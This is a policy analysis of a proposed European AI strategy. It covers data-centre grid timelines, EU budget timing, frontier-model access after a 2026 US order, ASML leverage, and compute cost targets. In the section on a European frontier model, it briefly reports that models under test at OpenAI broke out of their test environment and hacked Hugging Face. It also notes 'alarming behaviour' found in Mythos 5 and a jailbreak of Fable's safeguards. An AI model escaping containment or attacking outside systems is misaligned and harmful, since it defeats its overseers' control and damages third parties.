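The company can apply for a grid connection while it does the other work, but the wait determines where it can build. From January 2027, it has four years to get connected by the end of 2030. At the average wait in the old hubs, it would have had to apply between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023. New projects in those cities are in effect already too late for 2030, unless they get a flexible agreement or produce their own power.

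Waiting for the new law would also be too slow. A data centre that relies on it might not get its permit until 2029, and construction would then take two years, until 2031.

The gigafactories give a rough indication of how long such a programme takes. If there are no further delays, their first machines will be running about 40 months after von der Leyen announced them. A programme that took as long would have to start by August 2027 to deliver anything by the end of 2030.

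The authors are roughly right about data centres, because the decisions have to come by about 2027 and starting in 2026 leaves a small margin. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the rest of the plan. The EU could hire AI experts within months, and Madsen reports that the authors want some measures to start within a week. There is little reason to delay these steps, but they aren't urgent in the way data centres are, because they don't take years to build.

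### The EU budget for 2028 to 2034

The firmest date in the argument comes from the EU budget talks. In July 2025, the Commission proposed the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Parliament and the Council must also pass separate laws setting out what each programme can fund. The new money becomes available on 1 January 2028.

Last time, EU leaders took 26 months to agree on a budget, from May 2018 to July 2020, and finished five months before it began. At the same pace, they would reach a deal in September 2027. If the governments miss the start date, the spending limits from the old budget's last year stay in force until they agree. The EU would still have money, but a new AI programme could have none to spend.

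The54 calls for a dedicated sum for AI in both the European Competitiveness Fund and the next research programme. Some of the entrepreneurs and scientists behind it run companies that could receive the money, but they are right about the timing, because a later budget revision may add little. When the current budget was revised in 2024, the Commission asked for ten billion euros of new money for strategic technologies, and the governments gave 1.5 billion, all of it for defence.

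Still, the EU budget is only about one percent of the EU's economic output, and national governments can change their own budgets every year. If AI gets little in this round, the EU institutions lose a good deal of influence until 2035, but Germany or France could still spend as much as their voters accept. A budget that starts in 2028 also comes too late to pay for the early steps in the table above.

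### Three claims about delay

The claim that a window is closing can mean at least three things. The mildest is that acting earlier is better than acting later, which the evidence supports for the EU budget and for anything with a queue or a long construction period.

The 2030 target gets steeply harder to meet with each year of delay, because the same work must fit into less time. In a statement carried by trend.at, Schnitzer said that Europe needs another 45 gigawatts for data centres by 2030 if it doesn't want to depend on foreign powers for them. That is about 11 gigawatts a year from 2027 to 2030. CBRE expects Europe to reach 13 gigawatts at the end of 2026, a fifth more than a year before, so Europe is adding a little over two gigawatts a year. The two figures may not cover the same buildings, but the required pace is something like five times the present one. Starting a year later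 would raise the required pace to 15 gigawatts a year, and starting two years later would raise it to 22.5.

But these costs rise because of the deadline. If Europe accepted 15 percent in 2033 instead, most of the steep rise would disappear. The authors would have to justify the 2030 deadline, and their best reason is that transformative AI may have arrived by then, which again depends on the uncertain forecasts.

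The strongest claim is that Europe will permanently lose options if it waits. This is true of some specific options, such as a new data centre in Dublin in 2030 with an ordinary grid connection. The authors make the much larger claim that Europe could become irrevocably dependent. This could happen if the leading companies use their AI to build better AI and pull further ahead each year, or if Europe loses bargaining power, for example because China learns to make machines like ASML's. Both are plausible, but nobody can put a date on either, and Vestager's estimate of three to five years is an experienced politician's judgment rather than a measurement.

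Decisions to build data centres are also hard to reverse. *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026) gives the example of a planned German data centre that will use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ around 120 people. The grid capacity it takes will not be available for housing or industry. Kapoor wants developers to help pay for expanding the grid and to add renewable generation. Such conditions take time to negotiate, and governments will find it harder to do so once the data centre is built.

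### Earlier last chances

Others have given Europe similar warnings. In February 2025 researchers at the Technical University of Munich wrote in *Europe's AI Imperative* (2025) that Europe was at a "make-or-break moment". In July 2026 the Commission's experts gave it one to two years. The Europe2031 scenario showed Europe sidelined within a few years, and politicians debated it intensely, according to AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), a programme note for a Berlin workshop. At the end of November an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

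Sceptics can fairly point out that February 2025 was also called a make-or-break moment, and no obvious failure followed. The deadlines also vary a lot, which suggests that people choose them partly to get attention. If governments are told every year that this is their last chance, they will sensibly stop listening, even to a warning that is correct.

The best reply is that a missed chance often goes unnoticed at the time. European companies lost about half their share of the cloud market over five years, and no disaster marked the loss. A warning in 2017 of a last chance in cloud computing would have seemed alarmist in 2018 but would look fairly accurate today.

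This reply shows only that a warning can be right even if nothing happens when its deadline passes. It could equally be used to defend a bad warning, so it doesn't show that the September warning is right. A better test is whether a deadline has a mechanism behind it, regardless of how often people have raised the alarm. The grid queue and the budget calendar provide one, but the phrase "make-or-break moment" doesn't.

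### Falling prices and the case for waiting

The most serious argument for waiting is that AI is getting cheaper fast. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a buyer who waits a year saves more than 90 percent. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

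Falling prices help anyone who needs a fixed level of AI ability. A town hall that wants AI to sort its letters loses little by waiting for the price to drop, and a government that had bought several years' worth of AI use at early 2025 prices would have overpaid.

It helps much less with frontier AI, because the frontier keeps moving. The Remote Labor Index shows how much a small lag can matter. Its table lists Anthropic's November model at 41.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra, which had the near-perfect mathematics score in September, at about 21 percent. A country that always used the cheap model from a few months ago would pay very little, but in a year like 2026 it might get half as much finished work. Whether that is a bad bargain depends on the task, but it probably is for defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest model.

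Also, only part of what Europe has to buy gets cheaper over time. Chips improve every year, so buying them later gets more computing power for the same money. Land, permits and grid connections don't improve, and they have become harder to get in the old hubs. A sensible government would therefore start on the slow parts now and leave the chips until close to the opening date. The gigafactory tender already partly follows this order, since most of the chips come in its second phase.

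This approach also costs less if the authors are wrong about 2030. An empty site with a permit and a grid connection is still expensive, but it would cost far less than a hall full of ageing processors, and other industries could use it.

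## Securing access to the most capable AI systems

The first pillar of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* deals with guaranteed access to frontier AI, because data centres in Europe are of limited use if nobody will supply the best models to run in them. The authors prefer to rely on foreign systems because they estimate that seriously trying to catch up with the leading developers would cost about 800 billion euros in the first three years, according to Nič, and they think a half-hearted attempt is probably the worst option.

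The project would cost 800 billion euros over three years, or about 267 billion a year. The Commission has proposed an EU long-term budget of nearly two trillion euros for 2028 to 2034, or roughly 280 billion a year, so the project would use almost the entire annual budget. Spending half as much would probably bring less than half the benefit, because customers mostly want the best model. According to the authors' figures, which Nič repeats, the market pays a hundred times as much for access to American frontier models as for a European model close behind, and European developers earn less than two percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Nobody knows what a European model at the frontier would earn, since none exists.

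The authors call their alternative managed dependence. Europe would go on relying on foreign models, but would negotiate the terms in advance.

### How Europeans lost access in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most capable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

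The government apparently believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. MeriTalk reported that selected organisations got Mythos back on 27 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. According to Fortune (2026), the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

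The order wasn't aimed at Europe, and Americans lost access to the models too, but only because Anthropic couldn't separate its American customers from the rest. A company that checked nationality could have kept serving Americans, and a similar order in future might cut off only foreigners.

Anthropic's own choices kept Europeans waiting much longer. In April 2026 it gave an early version of Mythos to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The partners were mainly American companies, banks and government agencies, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The institute found that this version completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026).

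Accounts differ on when ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, say that Anthropic gave it access on 2 June. Heise reported that the timing and conditions were still open, and Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) that the agency gained access only in September. Most likely Anthropic offered access in June and the agency could use the model in September. By then American partners had been working with some version of Mythos for about five months.

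While Anthropic was holding back, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model and began contacting member states, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Europe is in a better position when several companies compete at the frontier than when one is far ahead.

But OpenAI also has to deal with Washington. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, all in the United States. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. The government lifted the restrictions about two weeks later, after tests at the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

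Price can also prevent access. GPT-6 Astra cost about two and a half times as much as its predecessor when OpenAI launched it on 3 September, and customers could not choose to keep their data in the EU. This was an obstacle for a hospital or ministry with strict data rules, but not for a European company that may store its data abroad. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the model didn't reach Europe at all.

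The September 2026 warning also predicts rationing. Companies can't build data centres fast enough to meet demand, and when capacity is short they may serve customers at home first, either because their government tells them to or because it suits them. None of the 2026 cases was clearly an example of such rationing. But American buyers do own most of the scarce hardware. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, puts the American share of advanced chip purchases at 80 percent (Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*).

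### Delays that Europe causes itself

Before 2026, most frontier models reached Europe on time. Researchers at GovAI, where one of the strategy's Research Leads works, examined 375 large language models. They found that 11 percent reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 percent in the UK (Figueiredo, 2026). The main regulatory cause was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases so far.

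GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* identifies only one period when the EU lacked the top-ranked model. In 2024 Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, while software developers could use it from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of any company, but delays overall became rarer.

New European rules could reverse this trend. In March 2026, 25 heads of European cloud companies asked for strict ownership and control requirements in the Cloud and AI Development Act. ICLE, an American think tank usually sceptical of regulation, warns that the act's treatment of frontier AI will determine which models Europeans can buy. Excluding American rivals would benefit the cloud companies but not customers who need the best model. A government that wants guaranteed access should at least make sure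 its own laws don't prevent it.

### Trading sites for access

The first pillar centres on a proposed bargain called "compute for access". AI companies urgently need sites where they can quickly build and connect data centres. A European country would offer a company a site and a fast permit in return for a contract guaranteeing access to its models on the same terms as customers in the company's home country. Nič explains that this access would include restricted programmes such as Glasswing.

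The data centre itself makes the contract enforceable. It costs tens of billions of euros and can't leave. If the company broke its promise, it would lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, its chips. This gives the host country much more power than an ordinary customer has, but mainly over the company:

| How access fails | Case | Would the contract help? |
|---|---|---|
| A government forbids it | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hardly, since the company must obey |
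| A company picks its first partners | Mythos, from April 2026 | Yes |
| A government asks for a limited release | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Partly |
| The price rises | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Only if the contract covers prices |
| Computing capacity runs short | No clear case yet | Yes, if Europe can detect unequal treatment |
| European rules deter the company | Some of the late or missing models | No |

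A contract therefore cannot make access "guaranteed". Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied the same evening, and it would have done so even with a contract in force. A company with a very expensive data centre in France would have more reason to lobby Washington for an exception, but it might not get one. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, also asks whether companies and foreign states would have enough reason to grant Europe such terms when so much of the technology remains foreign.

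Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European-made technology, thinks the whole bargain is a mistake. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she objects that the bargain's supporters would give up almost anything for American models. She criticises the Europe2031 scenario and the essays of Anton Leicht, one of the strategy's Research Leads, who thinks Europe's industrial data and expertise could make it valuable to American AI companies. In an earlier essay, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), Caffarra replies that tying European industry to these companies would let them capture even more of the economy.

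She is right that a country can overpay. Subsidised electricity and tax breaks would be a high price for a promise that Washington can override. A fast permit costs the public much less, provided the company pays for its own grid connection. Europe also wants many of these data centres anyway.

### The alliance and its chokepoints

The paper's other proposed source of bargaining power is the supply chain. According to Stanciuc, it calls for an alliance of willing member states to exploit the chokepoints that Europe already controls, above all ASML's chipmaking machines. The alliance would need the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and probably Germany, where Zeiss makes the machines' mirrors and Trumpf their lasers. Belgium hosts imec, a research centre where chipmakers test new manufacturing methods.

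One reason to start with a small group is that the 27 EU governments disagree on how to treat China, as CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) points out. The Brussels think tank also describes American export policy as unpredictable, and European leaders worry that any part of it could change in a deal between Washington and Beijing. But Washington could offer better terms to the countries outside a small group. The Centre for Future Generations recommends coordinating chip policy across the whole EU, starting with a detailed map of who depends on whom. Such a map would also help the alliance, because a threat can easily hurt the wrong country.

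### What ASML makes and who controls it

ASML's machines print the patterns of circuits onto silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in the best older machines. Shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines, so more transistors fit on a chip. The process has four main steps:

1. A laser hits tiny drops of molten tin, about 50,000 of them every second, and each drop turns into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light.
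2. Mirrors direct the light through a vacuum, since air and glass would absorb it.
3. The light reflects off a mask that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip.
4. More mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating.

The chipmaker then etches the pattern into the wafer and repeats the process for further layers. All leading AI chips depend on these machines.

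ASML needed about two decades to make EUV work in mass production. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV and sell older kinds of machine. A competitor would have to master the light source, the mirrors and the positioning of the wafer, and make them work together continuously. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in China had built a prototype, and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. Europe's monopoly will probably last some years, but perhaps not much beyond 2030.

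The Science Talk's *Europe's AI Value Chain Position* (2026), a blog post about a study for the Commission, puts Europe's market share at 80 to 90 percent in chipmaking equipment and below 5 percent in both cloud services and chips. The equipment figure fits lithography, the step that prints patterns onto chips, better than equipment as a whole, where American and Japanese companies are also very large. Europe is extremely strong in lithography but has few other strong positions in the chip industry.

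The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports under the EU's rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, largely because of American pressure. The United States also has direct influence, because its export rules cover foreign products that contain American technology. ASML's subsidiary Cymer develops and makes light sources in San Diego. If Washington stopped deliveries of these light sources, ASML could not finish new machines for any customer.

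### Would a threat work?

If the United States cut off a frontier model and the Dutch government responded by withholding EUV machines, the machines already in chip factories would keep running. A new machine takes months to install, and making a chip then takes about three months, so the supply of AI chips might not fall for a year. By contrast, European users of Fable lost access within hours, and that dispute was over in 19 days.

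Withholding spare parts and repairs would work much faster, possibly within weeks. But it would first hurt TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, none of which had cut anyone off. The resulting chip shortage would then reach Europe's own gigafactories, which need the same chips.

China has shown that a chokepoint can work against the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Washington relaxed some of its own export restrictions in the agreements that followed. But China didn't need American parts to do this, and it doesn't rely on American troops for its defence.

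The same autumn, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order after seven weeks.

American retaliation could cost far more. The EU sells over 500 billion euros of goods a year to the United States, so an extra ten percent tariff could mean up to 50 billion euros in duties, well above ASML's total sales for 2025. ASML would also suffer directly because its customers are abroad. DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* reports that it sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe in 2026. Lower sales would leave ASML less money for research. According to RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, the limits on sales to China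 are already having this effect, and American AI hardware also depends on ASML's research.

EU law is another obstacle for a small alliance. Trade policy belongs to the EU as a whole, although a member state may restrict exports for reasons of public security. Refusing a licence to get better terms on AI models would stretch that exception, and ASML could challenge the refusal in court. A general EU licence already covers most dual-use exports to the United States. The EU treaties let nine or more countries go ahead together in some areas, but not in those where only the EU can act, such as trade.

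The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows export restrictions against a country that uses trade or investment to force a change in European policy. At least 15 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population must first agree that coercion has occurred. An order like the one in June, which demanded nothing from Europe, would probably not qualify.

A few states can bargain much more easily over things they control themselves, such as sites, permits and public contracts, as long as they respect EU rules on subsidies and procurement. ASML is more useful as an unspoken deterrent. Other governments know that they would eventually lose their chip supply if they broke with Europe completely, which should discourage a long and deliberate cut-off. This deterrent wouldn't have helped with the 19 days in June or ENISA's three-month wait. RAND has recommended a similar approach to the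 Commission under the name "strategic indispensability", while Negele and colleagues consider Europe's leverage limited.

### The case for a European frontier model

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey draw the opposite conclusion from the same summer's events. They want medium-sized democracies to pool their chips, energy, researchers and data to build frontier models. No foreign government could then switch off the members' main model, and the members would have a say in how its developers train and test it.

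Their second reason is that even a customer with perfect access has no control over how a company handles safety problems. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute found alarming behaviour in Mythos 5, which Europe had been trying to get. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that a public partnership wouldn't automatically be safer, but its members could choose to go more slowly than companies in a race.

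The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) also argued that medium-sized economies cannot build frontier models alone and must choose between dependency and weakness. Pooling computing capacity has become more practical since then because distributed training lets data centres in different places work on the same model. But Europe still has little capacity to pool, and nobody has publicly shown that the newest distributed methods work at the scale of the largest models.

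Supporters often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a version in which researchers of many nationalities would share computing power from the gigafactories, and managers would move resources towards the most promising projects. CERN has 25 member states and shows that European countries can run a large scientific project together for decades. But it costs well under two billion euros a year and, unlike an AI developer, doesn't have to outdo its competitors every few months.

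The think tank earlier estimated that a CERN for AI would cost roughly 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years, less than a twentieth of the strategy's 800 billion. The smaller sum could fund a strong public laboratory with its own models and safety research, while the larger is meant to match the leading companies. The CERN proposal looks like the half-hearted attempt the strategy warns against, but that judgement is too harsh if the laboratory's main purpose is research and bargaining power, because neither requires the best model in the world.

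European companies want governments to support existing developers. After the June order, the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, called for a binding plan for European frontier models and triple the public investment in them. It asked for European alternatives rather than "more strategy papers". The chief executives of ASML, Airbus, Mistral, SAP and other companies made a broader appeal for European technology champions in *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet co-signed opinion piece with European technology companies*. Several of the companies behind these appeals would receive the resulting money or contracts.

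Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of large language models. It describes itself as a frontier company and asks the EU for faster procedures to attract talent and capital. In August 2026 it sold several years' worth of computing capacity, one gigawatt in total, from data centres it had yet to build. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that the buyers were ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM and the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts. ASML, the company at the centre of the alliance plan, is also a major shareholder in Mistral, so it has invested in the rival route too.

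These sales are a good sign because the buyers are committing their own money to a European supplier, but they are weaker evidence that Mistral can catch up. A gigawatt would be a large step for Europe, but the American leaders are also expanding, and Mistral depends on American chips. Washington could restrict those chips as it restricted Fable, so a European model would not end Europe's dependence on the United States. It would make that dependence less immediate, because chips Europe already owns would keep working after an export ban, while access to a model over the internet can end in an evening.

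The warning is more convincing than its critics on cost and time, but less convincing on how much protection a contract would give against a government order. A country could reasonably sign access contracts now and also pay for a smaller European effort, as long as nobody expects that effort to match the most capable systems by 2030.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models also give Europe a cheaper way to insure against losing access to AI. The developer of such a model publishes the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. A foreign government cannot switch off a copy that a ministry already has.

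Open models are quite close to the frontier on some measures. The best closed model leads the best open one by only 3.3 percent on the Arena Leaderboard, according to the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which CEPS cites. The leaderboard has people choose the better of two answers, and its scores work much like chess ratings. With scores around 1,500, a 3.3 percent lead is about 50 points, which means people prefer the closed model's answer roughly 57 times out of 100, a small loss for ordinary office work.

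The gap can be much larger on long, difficult tasks such as cyber defence, where small errors add up. A quick comparison of two answers doesn't measure this. In July 2026 the Commission adopted a plan on AI and cybersecurity, which the Council of the EU circulated to governments. The plan says existing models, including open ones, can already strengthen Europe's defences, but it treats frontier capabilities as critical. It includes a blueprint for "structured access" to advanced models, though The Record points out that the blueprint has no legal force.

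The supply of good open models isn't certain either. Many of the best come from China, which is considering restricting access to its models, according to Nič. Copies that Europeans have already downloaded would still work, but they would fall further behind newer models each month. Chinese models also need careful security checks before a ministry or power company can rely on them.

A public body would have to prepare a fallback in advance by choosing a model, testing it on its own work, reserving the hardware to run it and practising the switch. It could then have carried on with slightly worse tools on the morning of 13 June. Choosing and testing a replacement only after losing access to Fable could easily have taken longer than the 19 days it was unavailable.

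## Data centres and robotics: the plan for economic strength

The second pillar, economic strength, begins with construction because Europe needs attractive data centre sites to trade for access to AI models. Europe runs about five percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the plan is to raise that share to 15 percent by 2030. In the statement that trend.at carried, Schnitzer put the investment at around 1.3 trillion euros, for 45 gigawatts of additional power. She added that European companies could not manage this alone, so the EU would have to do more to attract foreign investment.

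### Where 15 percent comes from

The Centre for Future Generations attributes the starting figure of five percent to Epoch AI. The 15 percent target is close to Europe's share of the world economy, which may be why it was chosen. The Groupe d’études géopolitiques (2025), a think tank in Paris, had already used this reasoning to suggest a target of 16 percent by 2030. Europe also had 15 percent of the world's data centres of all kinds in 2024, down from more than 25 percent in 2015, according to the trade article *EU Unveils AI Plan to Triple Data Centre Capacity by 2032*. By that comparison the goal is modest, since it would only give Europe the same share in AI as in ordinary computing.

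But a proportionate share may be too small to help Europe in a negotiation. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the Europe2031 scenario, argues that anyone would hesitate to cut off a continent with half of the world's computing power. Nobody has shown that 15 percent would have the same effect. The paper forecasts that Europe will host only three to five percent at the end of the decade, against roughly 70 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. If the forecast is right, Europe will have to build quickly just to keep its current share.

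RAND advised the Commission in 2025 to set its goal as a share of world AI capacity instead of a multiple of what Europe already has. This measure is less misleading, because Europe could triple its own data centres and still fall behind. But it also means that a building boom in Texas would push Europe further from its target, and an American crash would bring it closer even if Europe built nothing.

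### What 45 gigawatts implies

Tripling Europe's share takes much more than tripling its capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. If the world's capacity doubles by 2030, Europe's has to grow sixfold. If the world's capacity triples, Europe's has to grow ninefold.

Schnitzer gave the 45 gigawatts without a calculation, but one can work backwards from it. Suppose the figure is exactly the gap between what Europe has now and 15 percent of the world total in 2030. With W for the world's AI computing capacity in gigawatts, this gives:

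45 = 0.15 × W(2030) − 0.05 × W(now)

Solving for the future total gives W(2030) = 300 + W(now)/3. The world would have at least 300 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2030, whatever it has today. Epoch AI put the total at roughly 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If it has doubled since, it is now about 60. The first two rows of the table show the world total implied by Schnitzer's 45 gigawatts, and the last two show what Europe must add for a given world total.

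| Assumption | World now | World in 2030 | Europe now | Europe in 2030 | Europe adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 GW gap, low starting point | 30 GW | 310 GW | 1.5 GW | 46.5 GW | 45 GW |
| 45 GW gap, high starting point | 60 GW | 320 GW | 3 GW | 48 GW | 45 GW |
| World capacity triples | 60 GW | 180 GW | 3 GW | 27 GW | 24 GW |
| World capacity doubles | 60 GW | 120 GW | 3 GW | 18 GW | 15 GW |

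In the second row, Europe's capacity grows sixteenfold in four years. In the first it grows 31-fold, because Europe starts from half as much.

Reaching a world total of 320 gigawatts in 2030 would require growth of about 52 percent a year from 60 gigawatts at the end of 2026. AI data centres have grown faster than that recently, so the total is conceivable, but it is far above what most forecasters expect for data centres of every kind. Roland Berger expects at most 340 gigawatts in 2035, five years later, and that includes data centres used for other purposes, such as storing photos and running banks. The International Energy Agency warns that data centres' energy demand could double by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Matilde Ciani of the Kiel Institute, a German economic research institute, expects China to triple its data centre capacity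 by 2030 and the United States to double its capacity (Ciani, in *Running into a debacle*).

European forecasts are also lower than Schnitzer's figure. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that demand for data centres in Europe would rise from 10 gigawatts in 2024 to 35 in 2030. That is an increase of 25 gigawatts over six years for all uses, including AI, whereas Schnitzer wants 45 gigawatts more in about four years.

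The most likely explanation is that the authors expect AI to keep growing about as fast as it has in the past two years, which fits their premise that transformative AI could arrive before 2030. The 45 gigawatts could also include a reserve, or data centres that do other work. Either way, the two numbers are consistent only if AI capacity grows very fast. If it merely doubles, Europe could reach 15 percent with a third of the gigawatts, so governments should keep the 15 percent share as their target and recalculate the gigawatts every year.

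### The 1.3 trillion euros

Schnitzer's two figures come to about 29 billion euros per gigawatt. Announced projects mostly cost more:

- OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, their American data centre programme, as 500 billion dollars for ten gigawatts. That is about 44 billion euros per gigawatt.
- In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates announced a one-gigawatt AI campus in France for 30 to 50 billion euros.
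- The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building an 11-billion-euro data centre in Brandenburg, one of the largest in Europe according to Euronews' *Brandenburg* (2026). Its initial grid connection of 200 megawatts gives 55 billion euros per gigawatt, though the company may add capacity later.

These comparisons are rough because companies like to announce large sums and don't always explain what the sums include. A data centre without chips costs something like ten billion euros per gigawatt, so Schnitzer's figure must cover a good part of the hardware. The figure could be right if chips get cheaper relative to the power they draw. At Stargate's price, though, 45 gigawatts would cost about two trillion euros.

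Spread over four years, 1.3 trillion euros is 325 billion a year, or just under two percent of the EU's annual output. This is more than two fifths of the extra investment Draghi wanted for all purposes. The EU's entire gigafactory call, at 30 billion euros, would pay for about one gigawatt. Deep Tech Momentum's *The €37 Billion Race*, an event organiser's article, puts expected data centre investment across Europe at 176 billion euros between 2026 and 2031. That figure may leave out the chips, but Schnitzer's sum is more than seven times as large and would be needed sooner.

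The total does not show the recurring cost of replacing equipment. A data centre's building and grid connection can last for decades, but its AI chips are usually out of date after about five years. Chips and other computing equipment make up more than half of an AI data centre's cost. If Europe did reach 15 percent in 2030, it would have to start spending hundreds of billions of euros again in the early 2030s to stay there.

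### Permits, power and foreign money

manage it lists extra energy, faster permits and a great deal of capital as the conditions for the target. Faster permits are the cheapest of these for the public. The Centre for Future Generations had earlier proposed special compute zones, areas in which a government prepares the permits and power for data centres in advance (Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones*), and the Commission has put a version of this idea into its draft Cloud and AI Development Act.

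Supplying the power is harder, because 45 gigawatts is about 70 percent of the capacity of France's 57 nuclear reactors. If the new data centres ran at 80 percent of their maximum, they would use about 315 terawatt-hours a year, roughly an eighth of the electricity the EU uses today. Ciani found that forecasters expect the annual use of the EU's data centres to rise from about 80 terawatt-hours to as much as 168 in five years, and even for this smaller increase she sees a "serious mismatch" between data centre plans and energy planning. The plan would add almost twice those 168 terawatt-hours to today's use.

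In *Revealed*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026), two journalists at Investigate Europe, analysed thousands of proposed data centres and found that the sector's electricity use could rise tenfold if companies built them all. Companies won't build them all, because developers often apply for several grid connections and use only one. So governments probably don't need to encourage more proposals, and giving serious projects priority in the queue for grid connections costs much less than a subsidy.

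The case for foreign money rests on the scale of investment. At the start of 2026, the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest more than 600 billion dollars that year. No group of European technology companies comes near this amount. European pension funds and insurers have the savings, but they would have to take much more risk than usual.

### Foreign-owned data centres and dependence

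Schnitzer wants the 45 gigawatts so that Europe doesn't depend on foreign powers for critical infrastructure, but she also wants foreigners to pay for much of it. Whether these aims are compatible depends on what the foreign investors would control.

An investor who only supplies money is the easiest case. If a Gulf state's fund owns a third of a data centre that a European company runs for European customers, the fund can't switch off anyone's AI model. The planned campus in France partly fits this pattern, since the Emirati fund MGX is developing it with the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia. The fund could refuse to pay for the next phase, which would be inconvenient but would take effect slowly.

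If an American cloud company owns and runs a data centre in Europe, American law can oblige it to hand over data stored there, and Washington could order it to stop serving certain customers. If Anthropic had run Fable 5 only on servers in Frankfurt in June 2026, European users would still have lost it, because Anthropic obeyed the order as a company, regardless of where its servers were. Euronews' *Deutschlands Rechenzentren* (2026) raises similar doubts about the independence of Germany, which ranks first in Europe for data centres.

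Even so, a foreign-owned data centre in Europe leaves its host country better off than one in Virginia because, as with the compute-for-access contracts, the owner can't move the building. In a long crisis, a government could requisition it. The chips would still work for a while, and with engineers and software, Europeans could run open-weight models on them. This would help in a conflict that lasts for months, but only a little in one that lasts 19 days.

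Some European companies want the law to require European ownership. The 25 cloud executives who wrote to the Commission in March asked it to copy the European Defence Fund's test of "effective control", according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). The Defence Fund generally excludes companies under foreign control unless their host government gives security guarantees. Applying this test to all data centres would make it practically impossible to reach 45 gigawatts by 2030, because it would exclude the companies with the most money and experience. The test is much more reasonable for the small part of the capacity that serves hospitals, ministries and power grids, though the chips there would still be American.

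### Whether better algorithms make the target obsolete

The target rests on the assumption that computing power matters most. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave evidence that complicates this assumption. He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more from the same hardware, has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

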